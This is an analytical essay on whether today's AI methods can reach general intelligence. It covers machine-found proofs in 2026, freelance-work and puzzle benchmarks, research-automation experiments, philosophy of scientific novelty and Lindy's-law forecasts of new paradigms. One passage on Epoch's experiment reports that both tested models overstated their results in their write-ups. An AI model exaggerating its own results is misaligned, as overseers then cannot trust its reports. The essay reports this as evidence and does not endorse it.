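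People contributed more to this than the 88 hours suggest, because they had identified a promising route before the agents started. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They made a breakthrough on 15 August, and Willison reports that OpenAI's team was using a similar approach. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, began the research programme behind Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result that needs no outside force.

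OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, seems to have needed less guidance. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its translation into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to the following day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's coverage as saying that the company released 377 mathematical results that month, most of them produced from a single prompt each. If the local smoothing proof was typical, people supplied the question, one prompt and several decades of earlier mathematics.

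The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about very differently. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes it as a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some trivial cases. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

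In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to solve the problem but had found a new result about the zeros. Alpöge then worked with Claude for months, guiding it repeatedly, and released a proof on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Nobody could referee that by reading it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers checked it in a day:

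1. Experts in number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the library's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, some by other groups and in other programming languages, accepted every step.

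LeCun's formula shows what the proof does to his argument. Suppose that each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and that errors were permanent. The chance of getting all 17 million lines right would be

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^17,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁷

or about one in 24 million. The proof exists because errors are not permanent when a program rejects a faulty step and the model tries again. LeCun's algebra would still apply to work in which nothing catches the mistakes.

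The results are mixed evidence on Thomas's claim. A 35-year-old conjecture and hundreds of smaller results, obtained with little guidance, are strong evidence that the creativity does not all come from the person in the conversation. But the hardest problem did need a specialist. Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis when Anthropic simply asked it to, but it had a proof three months later, after an expert, Alpöge, had spent much of that time guiding it. The model may also have improved in the meantime, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to Alpöge.

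None of this required a break with current methods. The systems are language models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and the most important tool, Lean, is more than ten years old. Running thousands of agents together is new, but the sufficiency view allows for additions of this kind.

Critics have generally replied that mathematics is a special case. LeCun attributes success in mathematics to its predictable sequences, and Marcus expects models to do best where a computer can check the answer. This explanation fits the evidence well, but it would be more convincing if more critics had predicted before 2026 that machines would soon prove major conjectures without being generally intelligent.

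Hassabis's claim that posing a conjecture like Riemann's is harder than proving it remains untested. People chose all three of these problems, one of them in 1859. Claude's result in August comes closest to an exception, because nobody had asked for it. Claude also offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Anthropic describes the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, which is useful but far from proposing a question that mathematicians would work on for a century.

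### Long practical work

Most work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do projects that freelancers were paid for, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

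A sixteenfold increase in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with a plateau in language models. Developers achieved it with the same basic methods of pretraining, reinforcement learning and tools, although they don't publish enough detail to rule out some new technique within those methods.

The result is less impressive as a measure of whether a machine could do the job. Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly three projects in five. If a client needed five such projects, and success on each was independent of the others, the chance of five acceptable results would be

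0.413⁵ ≈ 1.2%

Some kinds of project are much harder for models than others, so real failures cluster, and a client who learned which kinds to delegate would do better than this. A freelancer can also ask questions and revise the work, which the index doesn't measure.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. On the freelance projects, Astra scored only about 21%, while Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in the same table. A nearly perfect score on unfamiliar puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how good a model is at practical work, or even of which of two models is better at it.

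This is roughly what Marcus predicted in September. He also still has a bet, made at the end of 2024 with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, about whether AI will be able to do ten difficult tasks. As of September 2026, before the mathematical results of October and November, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. The index will be a fairer test of his view than any single task, because it can show gradual progress. If the best score passes 90% by the end of 2027, he will find it hard to maintain that current methods work only where a computer can check the answers.

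### Learning on the job

Sutton's claim that a model with fixed weights can't really learn from experience has held up better than most, although the ARC-AGI-3 results weaken it. In Frieder's system, agents learn each game only through their context and their own files, with no training of the weights on the test games. They test hypotheses with short bursts of actions, then write down confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one processor, so a model can learn a new game within hours without changing its weights.

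The nine-hour results may not hold over a year. When Astra had to rely on the notes it chose to write, it lost more than a third of its score. It had worked out things it needed later but had not written them down. This happened within a single game, and the problem could be much worse over several months in a job, where the model would have to compress its memories repeatedly without knowing which details would matter. People also leave important details out of handover notes, but they don't have to write such notes for themselves every few hours.

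Better memory systems may fix this. Extra memory raised the result from 62.7% to 99.9%, but it only preserved the model's reasoning within one game. No test described here shows a model steadily improving at a job over months, as a new employee does.

### Learning from few examples

Sutskever's complaint that models need far more data than people is harder to test, because the answer depends on which data one counts. Astra needed about half as many actions as people to finish the games, but it had already trained on an enormous amount of text and had probably practised on many other games. It is more efficient than a person if only experience with the new game counts, but thousands of times less efficient if all experience counts.

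Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a fair comparison should count the earlier training. But it should then also count what people bring from experience and evolution, and nobody knows how to convert that into tokens.

One way around the problem is to skip pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles and nothing else. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles but not the test answers. The network learns a separate code for each puzzle, which lets it use what the puzzles have in common. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network scored 44% on the first version of the test and 7% on the second.

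This is an impressive result for 67 cents, and it shows that transformers can learn something from very little data. But the score is far below the 98.5% and 95.8% of the large pretrained models, which suggests that much of their success comes from what they learned beforehand. Vakde thinks the benchmark is still unsolved as a test of data efficiency and set out to find the limits of today's deep learning methods. The evidence so far supports Sutskever's claim that models learn inefficiently. However, progress on freelance projects suggests that models may be able to match people at a good deal of work without learning more efficiently.

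### Inventing a new method

Researchers have begun to test the indirect version of the sufficiency view, in which AI systems invent whatever AGI still needs.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The score is the share of the human method's improvement that the model's own method achieved:

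share = (model's result − baseline) / (human result − baseline)

For example, if the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 60, a model that achieved 15% of that gain would score 51.5. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

GPT-5.6 Sol could not reinvent a training method that people had recently found, which is one of the clearest recent results in the critics' favour. Yet OpenAI says the same model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. One likely reason for the difference is that a proof checker gives a definite answer at once, whereas a training experiment takes hours, costs money and may mislead by chance. A model that exaggerates its findings will struggle to learn from such experiments.

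The comparison is harsh on the models in one respect, because Epoch chose a method that worked, while many human researchers were presumably trying other ideas that didn't. A typical researcher given the same budget and no hints might not have achieved 15% either. The test shows that these models don't match a successful research team, which is a higher standard than a typical researcher.

Epoch also tried two newer models. They did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. This problem will recur because public discoveries enter the training data of the next models, which makes the test invalid by the time models are good enough to be worth testing.

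Testing agents on unpublished research avoids the problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose human answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and researchers may be strict judges of someone else's attempt at their own study. Still, the result agrees with Epoch's, and together they suggest that in mid-2026 agents were much better at carrying out research than at deciding what would make it worthwhile.

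These results may not last. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and its successor scored 62.7% under the same conditions in September. The critics seem to have been right about invention as of the summer of 2026, but there is no sign yet of whether the limit is permanent.

### Models that have never heard of Einstein

Hassabis's Einstein Test would test originality more cleanly, because a model trained only on text from before a discovery couldn't have copied it.

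Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained Ranke-4B, a family of models, on historical text with cut-off dates as early as 1913. They built the models to study how people in the past thought, not to test discovery, but the project shows why the Einstein Test is difficult. The models trained on about 80 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a leading model uses, because people had written and preserved much less by then. A model of that size would probably fail to discover relativity whether or not language models are capable of it in principle, so we would learn very little from its failure.

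Success would be much more informative, but only if the text contained no later material, since an editor's footnote or a misdated book could give the answer away. The questions put to the model could also give it away. For example, "What would follow if the speed of light were the same for every observer?" already contains much of Einstein's idea. A good experiment would have to test whether the model could identify a problem in the physics of its day without such hints.

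### Whether machines can change concepts

Philosophers were arguing about machine originality before these results. In *What kind of novelties can machine learning possibly generate?* (2020), Emanuele Ratti argued that in molecular biology, machine learning either finds new instances of what scientists already know or produces models that are new only in a weak sense. In his view, it searches the possibilities within a theory more systematically than people can, but it does not change the theory's basic categories. Heather Champion is more optimistic, arguing in *Strong Novelty Regained* that machine learning can produce strongly novel results, particularly when it works without guidance from a field's local theory.

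Part of the disagreement is about how much has to change before a result counts as strongly novel. An algorithm might sort cells into groups that no biologist had thought of and existing theory didn't suggest. A biologist then has to decide whether the groups mean anything. Ratti could say that a person makes the conceptual change at that point. Champion could reply that the person would have had nothing to interpret without the algorithm.

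In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues separate these cases by the role AI plays. It can act as a microscope that reveals what people could not otherwise see, as a source of inspiration for human ideas, or as an agent that understands something itself. Their test for the third role is whether the AI can teach its new understanding to a human expert. In 2022 they knew of no AI that had done so.

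The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the distinction. A mathematician quoted in the Quanta coverage that Torres summarises says it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. It may well contain new concepts, but no human understands it yet, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years. Claude will have passed Krenn's test, in one of the most demanding fields, if it can explain those ideas so that number theorists start to use them on other problems. If people have to extract the ideas from the 17 million lines themselves, Claude will have been closer to a microscope.

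Astra's shorthand for the ARC games is a much smaller example, but it is evidence for the opposite conclusion. When its existing vocabulary did not fit a game, the model made up new terms that people could read. The game had only a few elements, however, whereas a scientific concept has to be useful to other people in circumstances its inventor never considered.

### Better predictions from the old framework

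Some people worry that AI will make conceptual change less likely even if it speeds up science, because a flexible model can fit the data well without anyone revising the theory behind it. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and described the planets' paths with circles moving on circles. They could always have matched the observations more closely by adding more circles. A powerful predictor trained on those observations would have given them excellent forecasts, and so less reason to consider Copernicus's theory. Zahavy made much the same point about Newton's theory of gravity.

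Some evidence suggests that AI already draws scientists towards familiar topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined tens of millions of papers and found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but the range of topics they study is nearly 5% narrower. This is probably because AI works best where there is already a lot of data. However, the narrowing is small, and most of the AI-assisted papers used older kinds of machine learning.

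The mathematical results of 2026 partly answer the worry, because they are proofs rather than predictions and because OpenAI and Anthropic aimed their systems at problems that had defeated every existing method. But they also fit the pattern, since people had already stated the questions precisely and a program could check the answers. A new scientific framework usually arrives without a precise question or an automatic check, and scientists may take decades to agree that it is better than the old one. Developers don't yet have a training signal for this kind of work.

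## Whether the arrival of a new paradigm can be predicted

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that general intelligence may not be far off even if the critics are right that it needs a new paradigm. He thinks there is a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as big as deep learning within five. People who expect language models to become AGI often give similar dates, so in his view the need for a new paradigm is a poor reason to stop worrying.

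### How Alexander gets his dates

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after a story about comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. In Alexander's version, if t years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, the chance of waiting more than another x years is

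P(wait > x) = t / (t + x)

The formula equals one half when x is t, so the median wait is t. It equals three quarters when x is t/3, so there is a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than t/3.

| Size of advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

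Alexander doesn't give the figures in the last column, but anyone who accepts the three-year figure should also accept a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for something as big as the transformer.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows where such a formula can come from. Imagine that new paradigms arrive at a constant rate k, which nobody knows. For any particular k, the chance of going t years without one is e^(−kt). If every rate from zero to some maximum K is equally likely at the start, the average chance is

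S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1 / (Kt)

when Kt is large. Dividing S(t + x) by S(t) gives t/(t + x). A long wait doesn't make paradigms any rarer, but it is evidence that they were rare all along.

### When age is a poor guide

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different argument. If you come across something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, Gott used this reasoning to predict that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

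In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) accepts Gott's reasoning only for something whose age is unknown. Once you know the age, you also need some idea of how long such things usually last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Six were over ten years old, and Gott's formula gave each of these an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would die before then, with two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

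Caves concludes that the formula is the best available guide only when nothing suggests a natural time scale. Unlike dogs, AI paradigms have no typical lifespan, so they suit the formula better. But developing one takes time, because people have to test the idea, build the tools and persuade others to try it. The nine-year record is also short, and Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, warn that this kind of estimate does worst when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

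### Which advances to count

Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. But each of his estimates uses only one of these dates. Sevilla and Erdil give a formula that uses several:

P(wait > x) = (1 + x/T)^(−S)

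S is the number of advances and T is the time since the first one. With a single advance, it is the same as Alexander's formula. If neural networks date from 1957, his list can produce very different forecasts:

| Advances counted | S | T | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything since 2010 | 4 | 16 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 2 | 16 | 2 years | 7 years |
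| The transformer only | 1 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| All six | 6 | 69 | 3 years | 8 years |
| The first four | 4 | 69 | 5 years | 13 years |
| Neural networks only | 1 | 69 | 23 years | 69 years |

Alexander's three years is near the middle of the table, but the 25% figure ranges from one year to 23. Much of that range comes from the 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning, which his estimates leave out. Someone who applied his method in 2009, counting from 1967, would have put the chance of a new paradigm within a year at about 2%, and deep learning arrived the next year. One such miss doesn't refute the method, but there have been too few advances to tell whether it is well calibrated.

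The right starting date also depends on what someone thinks is missing. LeCun would keep deep learning, so he needs an advance about as big as the transformer. David Deutsch thinks a theory of creativity is missing, and says nobody has made progress on one since the field began in 1956. For an event that has never happened, Sevilla and Erdil recommend the single-advance formula, with T as the time people have spent searching without success. With T at 70 years, Deutsch's theory has a 25% chance of arriving within about the next 23 years.

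A more serious problem is that the next big paradigm may not be the one AGI needs. Alexander's list contains only ancestors of today's language models, so every advance on it turned out to matter for them. Nobody knows in advance which new idea will have descendants like that. If only a fraction q of future paradigms would lead to AGI, the formula becomes

P(wait for the right one > x) = t / (t + qx)

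If t is nine years and q is one third, the right paradigm has a 25% chance of arriving within nine years, and the median wait is 27 years. Alexander's argument still works in a weaker form, because a 25% chance within nine years is too high to ignore. But his three-year figure assumes that the next paradigm of the right size will be enough.

### Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

The formula also assumes that paradigms arrive at a constant rate. They could become rarer if researchers find the easiest ideas first, or more common if many more people are looking. Ord's mathematics covers both cases. If the rate is proportional to tᵝ, where t is the time since the last paradigm, the formula becomes approximately

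P(wait > x) = (t / (t + x))^(β + 1)

For an advance as big as the transformer, this gives:

| How the rate changes | β | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves when the elapsed time quadruples | −0.5 | 7 years | 27 years |
| Stays constant | 0 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Doubles when the elapsed time doubles | 1 | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known evidence that they are. The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, it found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

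The OECD explains that the "effective" number of researchers is how many scientists the research budget could employ if it paid for nothing else, not an actual headcount. Bloom and colleagues also set a demanding standard, by which ideas are getting harder to find unless a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. By that standard, 18 times as many researchers should have doubled chip density about every six weeks instead of every two years. The OECD notes that many people do not frame the question this way.

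But their finding doesn't mean progress is stopping. In the 2017 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues say exponential growth has continued because increased effort offset the fall in productivity. *Draft for comment* argues that many readers from outside academic economics have misunderstood this. Alexander makes a similar point about paradigms, saying that fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the gap between advances roughly constant. He notes that AI has gained researchers unusually fast and expects AI systems to help too, so he thinks Lindy's law, if anything, overestimates the wait for a new paradigm.

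François Chollet once used much the same pattern to argue against an intelligence explosion. In an undated essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he estimated that computers were a million times faster than in 1960 but that libraries of algorithms were only a few times better. He thought AI had progressed in a straight line since the 1950s because making an impact within a given field gets exponentially harder. Alexander needs roughly this kind of steady progress for a constant rate. But Chollet's explanation applies within a field, and a new paradigm may open a field where the easy discoveries haven't been made yet.

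Chip density is a poor guide to how often paradigms arrive, since most of the work behind it refines an existing technology. The number of people looking for an alternative to language models matters more. Someone who joins a large laboratory to improve its next model adds to the number of AI researchers but may do nothing to bring a new paradigm closer. In 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic about near-term AGI, complained that unorthodox AI research was hard to fund, and cited Richard Sutton in support. This has been less true since LeCun's fundraising, though an unknown researcher with a better idea may still not get funding.

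AI assistance could have the same bias. *How AI could slow scientific progress* warns that AI could widen the gap between the number of papers scientists publish and the number of breakthroughs, because academia already rewards quantity and scientists have limited attention. So far, AI agents have been better at carrying out research than at choosing it. That helps a laboratory refine what it has and would help it test a new idea, but does much less to produce one. Calling Lindy's law an upper bound is therefore too optimistic, although a constant rate is a reasonable guess.

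### From an obscure paper to general intelligence

An invention also takes time to become useful. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, a large laboratory could quickly supply enough compute to use it to train a model the size of a human brain.

A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025 tested this idea. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard's strict definition required a machine to match people in reliability, adaptability, creativity and data efficiency. Bouchard expected something better than language models eventually, but thought it "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to AGI in seven years, even if someone found it soon.

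Steven Byrnes, who also expects a new paradigm, thought this was far too confident. He asked readers to imagine a prediction made in 2018 about a method known from only a paper or two: within seven years, it would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and some 40,000 papers, and go from failing an eighth-grade science test to solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. All of this happened, he said, though anyone in 2018 would have called it extremely unlikely.

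Bouchard answered that language models had still not become AGI after those seven years, so the example showed a lot of progress but not necessarily enough. Progress can also take much longer. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to adjust a network's weights, around 1970, and deep learning took about four more decades to succeed. Bouchard also pointed out that LeCun published his plan for human-level AI in 2022 and, two years later, still expected it to take at least another decade.

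Byrnes agreed that getting from the first obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years. But he thought the right method might already have been in development for a decade or more, unnoticed because it had not yet done anything impressive. He was interested in how long AGI would take after the last obscure paper, when the results became too good to ignore.

Byrnes and Bouchard were therefore timing different things. Byrnes starts when a method is already impressive, which makes a short wait much more likely, while Bouchard starts at conception and so includes decades that may already have passed. We can't tell from either approach how long AGI will take from today. If somebody published the first paper on a method in 1989, the method could take 40 years in total and still be only three years away.

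Byrnes's example also has a selection problem, since he chose a method that was obscure in 2018 and later succeeded. Most of its rivals from that year are still obscure. The example is therefore a poor guide to how often such a rise happens, though this doesn't affect his claim that one is possible.

They also disagreed about how much of today's hardware and software a new method could use. Byrnes thought that much more compute and better software would give later inventors a head start. A commenter, titotal, replied that developers had designed much of this for current AI, and that a different approach would probably run into other bottlenecks. Byrnes said that general tools, such as those for running programs on many machines, had helped deep learning despite being built for other purposes. Bouchard agreed about general tools but doubted that software made for deep learning would help with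 ideas outside it.

The answer probably depends on what the new paradigm is. LeCun's JEPA models are neural networks, so they can use existing chips and much of the existing software. Chollet's search for short programs might need different software, or even different hardware. Alexander's argument is therefore stronger for proposals that, like LeCun's, stay closer to current methods.

Combining the Lindy estimate with a delay shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, which nobody has made yet. The chance of reaching AGI within seven years would be:

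| Delay from invention to AGI | If any such advance is enough | If only one in three is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 21% |
| 2 years | 36% | 16% |
| 5 years | 18% | 7% |
| 7 years or more | 0% | 0% |

These figures shouldn't be taken literally, but they show that to get below 0.1%, Bouchard has to be almost certain that the delay will be close to seven years or longer. Byrnes said he would not have bothered to object to a figure below 20%, and most of the table is compatible with such a figure.

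Alexander also argues that the delay would be short because he thinks that if scaling language models stops working, laboratories will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about, find one that works, and continue from where they left off. Something like this happened with reinforcement learning, but that built on existing models. Sutton's agents would have to learn from the beginning, so laboratories that switched to them would not be able to continue from where they left off.

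### Ideas nobody has had yet

Some philosophers think forecasts like these are impossible in principle. In a 1957 book, Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because predicting it requires spelling it out, and whoever does that already has the concept. In his example, someone in the Stone Age who predicts the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and invents it by describing the rim, spokes and hub.

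The philosopher Veli Virmajoki discusses both arguments in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, along with a third that resembles one by Maurice Finocchiaro. Suppose a theory implies that scientists will discover some surprising fact. If they don't already believe the fact, they don't have enough reason to believe the theory, so they can't use it to predict the discovery. By the time the discovery confirms the theory, it is too late to make the prediction. This argument assumes that belief is all or nothing. A physicist can think that a theory has a 60% chance of being right, and so give at least a 60% chance to a discovery it implies.

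Nicholas Rescher, another philosopher, argued that we cannot predict science's future questions any more than its future answers. Aristotle could not have wondered about the details of modern genetics, because he lacked the concepts. Rescher also pointed out that geologists can estimate how much gold is left in the ground because they know the size of the Earth, but we can't estimate what share of all discoveries we have made because we don't know how much remains to be discovered. AI forecasters have the same difficulty when they estimate how far away AGI is.

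There is also historical evidence that scientists overlook important possibilities. In *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future. Part 3*, Virmajoki describes the "problem of unconceived alternatives", raised by the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when their evidence supported a very different one equally well, but nobody had thought of it yet. For example, Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's, and in Stanford's view the evidence for each earlier theory supported the later ones just as strongly. Scientists today are probably also overlooking theories that their evidence supports equally well.

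Stanford's argument gives reason to distrust arguments by elimination about AI. Rejecting symbolic programs, JEPA and brain-like reinforcement learning would show that scaling language models is the only way to reach AGI only if those four were the only options. The same condition applies to rejecting language models and concluding that one of the other three must be right. Stanford's examples are theories that explain the same evidence, whereas AI paradigms are mostly methods. But Darrell Rowbottom has extended the argument to models, methods and instruments, so the difference may not matter much.

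Stathis Psillos, who defends the view that our best theories are approximately true, doubts that the past is a good guide here, because modern theories are more precise and have passed harder tests, and because scientists have done most of their work in recent, fairly stable decades. Stanford replied in 2019 that today's scientists may be even worse at imagining radical alternatives, because specialisation and the funding of big science make it risky to challenge an accepted theory. AI seems to fit both descriptions poorly, since it has no settled theory of the kind Psillos has in mind, and some of its best-known researchers have raised large sums to challenge the dominant approach.

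### What can be predicted without knowing the idea

Virmajoki accepts that the content of future science may be unpredictable, but thinks we can still say something about it. He makes three points.

Arguments like MacIntyre's assume that radical changes are coming. If current theories were completely secure, people could use them to predict later results. In AI, these arguments therefore have force only if AGI needs a radically new idea. They can't be used against someone who thinks current methods are enough, because they assume the need for a new idea, which that person disputes.

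Virmajoki's second point is that there are important things to know about the future of science besides its discoveries. Engineers can't be sure that fusion power will be commercially useful, but they can judge whether an expensive experiment is good enough to find out. Similarly, nobody knows whether the agents Sutton proposes would outperform a language model, but researchers can say roughly what a fair test would look like and what it would cost.

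Finally, Virmajoki thinks studying the future mostly means working out what different assumptions would lead to, so that people can prepare for several possibilities. He is much less hopeful about predicting particular events, which depend on accidents and individual decisions. An invention is one of these events, so his reply doesn't show that anyone can predict when a paradigm will arrive.

MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out predicting when a new paradigm will arrive. He showed that nobody can describe a radically new concept before having it, but people can forecast when something will arrive without describing it. For example, a person could predict that by 2035 someone will build a machine that can learn an unfamiliar office job in a month, without knowing how the machine will work. Rescher agreed that people can predict that a discovery will happen but not its details, and he thought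 that forecasts become less reliable as they become more specific. On that view, "a new paradigm within 20 years" is a safer prediction than "JEPA will produce AGI by 2032", but it is less useful to anyone deciding what to build.

Earthquakes show that timing can be partly predictable even when individual events are not. In 2022, Sevilla and Erdil used the dates of three large earthquakes in Chile to estimate a 62% chance of another before 2030. Using 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, they got 56%. Neither estimate required knowing where the next earthquake would start.

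Paradigms are harder to forecast than earthquakes because there have been only a handful, and they have less in common with one another. People also choose what counts as a paradigm after seeing what it led to, whereas a seismograph measures an earthquake's size when it happens. People can still estimate when a new paradigm will arrive without knowing what it will be, but the range of plausible dates is very wide.

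### Confident denials

If nobody can predict new ideas, nobody can be sure they are far away. In the argument with Byrnes, Bouchard cited Deutsch's view that predicting new science amounts to creating it, and called guessing at probabilities nearly pointless. Byrnes replied that being unable to know how long a new paradigm will take is no reason to call seven years extremely unlikely. Bouchard then said the estimate came from an intuition formed by watching AI progress. Deutsch can reasonably say that nobody has the missing idea today, but when he says that AGI is nowhere near, he too is estimating how long the idea will take to arrive.

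A sceptic can say that AGI probably won't come from a new paradigm by 2030 without claiming to know what that paradigm would be, because major paradigms are rare and most years pass without one. Even Alexander's formula gives a 90% chance that nobody will make an advance as big as the transformer in the next year.

Alexander's formula gives a chance as low as 0.1% of success within seven years only if the search has already failed for about 7,000 years. Someone could still defend that figure by naming an obstacle that is almost certain to take more than seven years to overcome. In 2025 Bouchard's obstacles included language models' failure on unfamiliar puzzles and their lack of any new scientific discovery, and Bouchard agreed that significant improvement in such areas would be a reason to expect AGI sooner. AI systems overcame those two obstacles within about a year, nearly solving ARC-AGI-2,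 on which Bouchard had put the best score at under 30%, and proving major conjectures.

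## How historians judge predictions about machine intelligence

Popular histories of AI usually describe a cycle. In an AI "spring", researchers make exciting promises, and investors and governments fund their work. When the promises fail, the funding disappears and a "winter" follows. People who doubt today's forecasts of general intelligence often cite this cycle, but some historians think this account is partly wrong.

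### Springs and winters

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the AI winter usually dated from 1974 to 1980 never happened. The standard account blames a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, which criticised British AI research. Haigh cites membership figures for SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, a large society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Funding may well have tightened at a few famous laboratories. But researchers from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so people came to remember the laboratories' difficulties as a decline across the whole field.

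Haigh does accept that there was an AI winter in the late 1980s. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes how expert systems, the if-then programs of that decade, attracted a rush of investment. The computer maker DEC said that two of them saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, however, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. In 1984, the Yale researcher Drew McDermott had described a worst case in which the big military and Japanese projects would fail, start-ups would collapse, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research. Haigh thinks events closely matched this scenario, which McDermott had called unlikely.

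The renaming matters to anyone who uses this history to forecast. Researchers who worked on neural networks in those years called their field machine learning or pattern recognition, and a leading AI textbook of 1983 dismissed their approach in two sentences. Someone who judged progress by how "AI" was doing would have seen stagnation while researchers were developing the predecessors of today's models. According to a summary in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues in a column on the winter years that lost faith in the dominant approaches "created space for new ideas".

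Technology's Stories takes the more traditional view that AI booms "have always been followed by busts". But "always" covers only two booms, between 1956 and 1996. A simple rule from Laplace estimates the chance that a pattern will repeat as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is how often it has happened in n opportunities. Two busts after two booms give 75%. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, one bust in two gives 50%. Neither figure deserves much trust, and the gap between them comes entirely from a dispute about a single decade.

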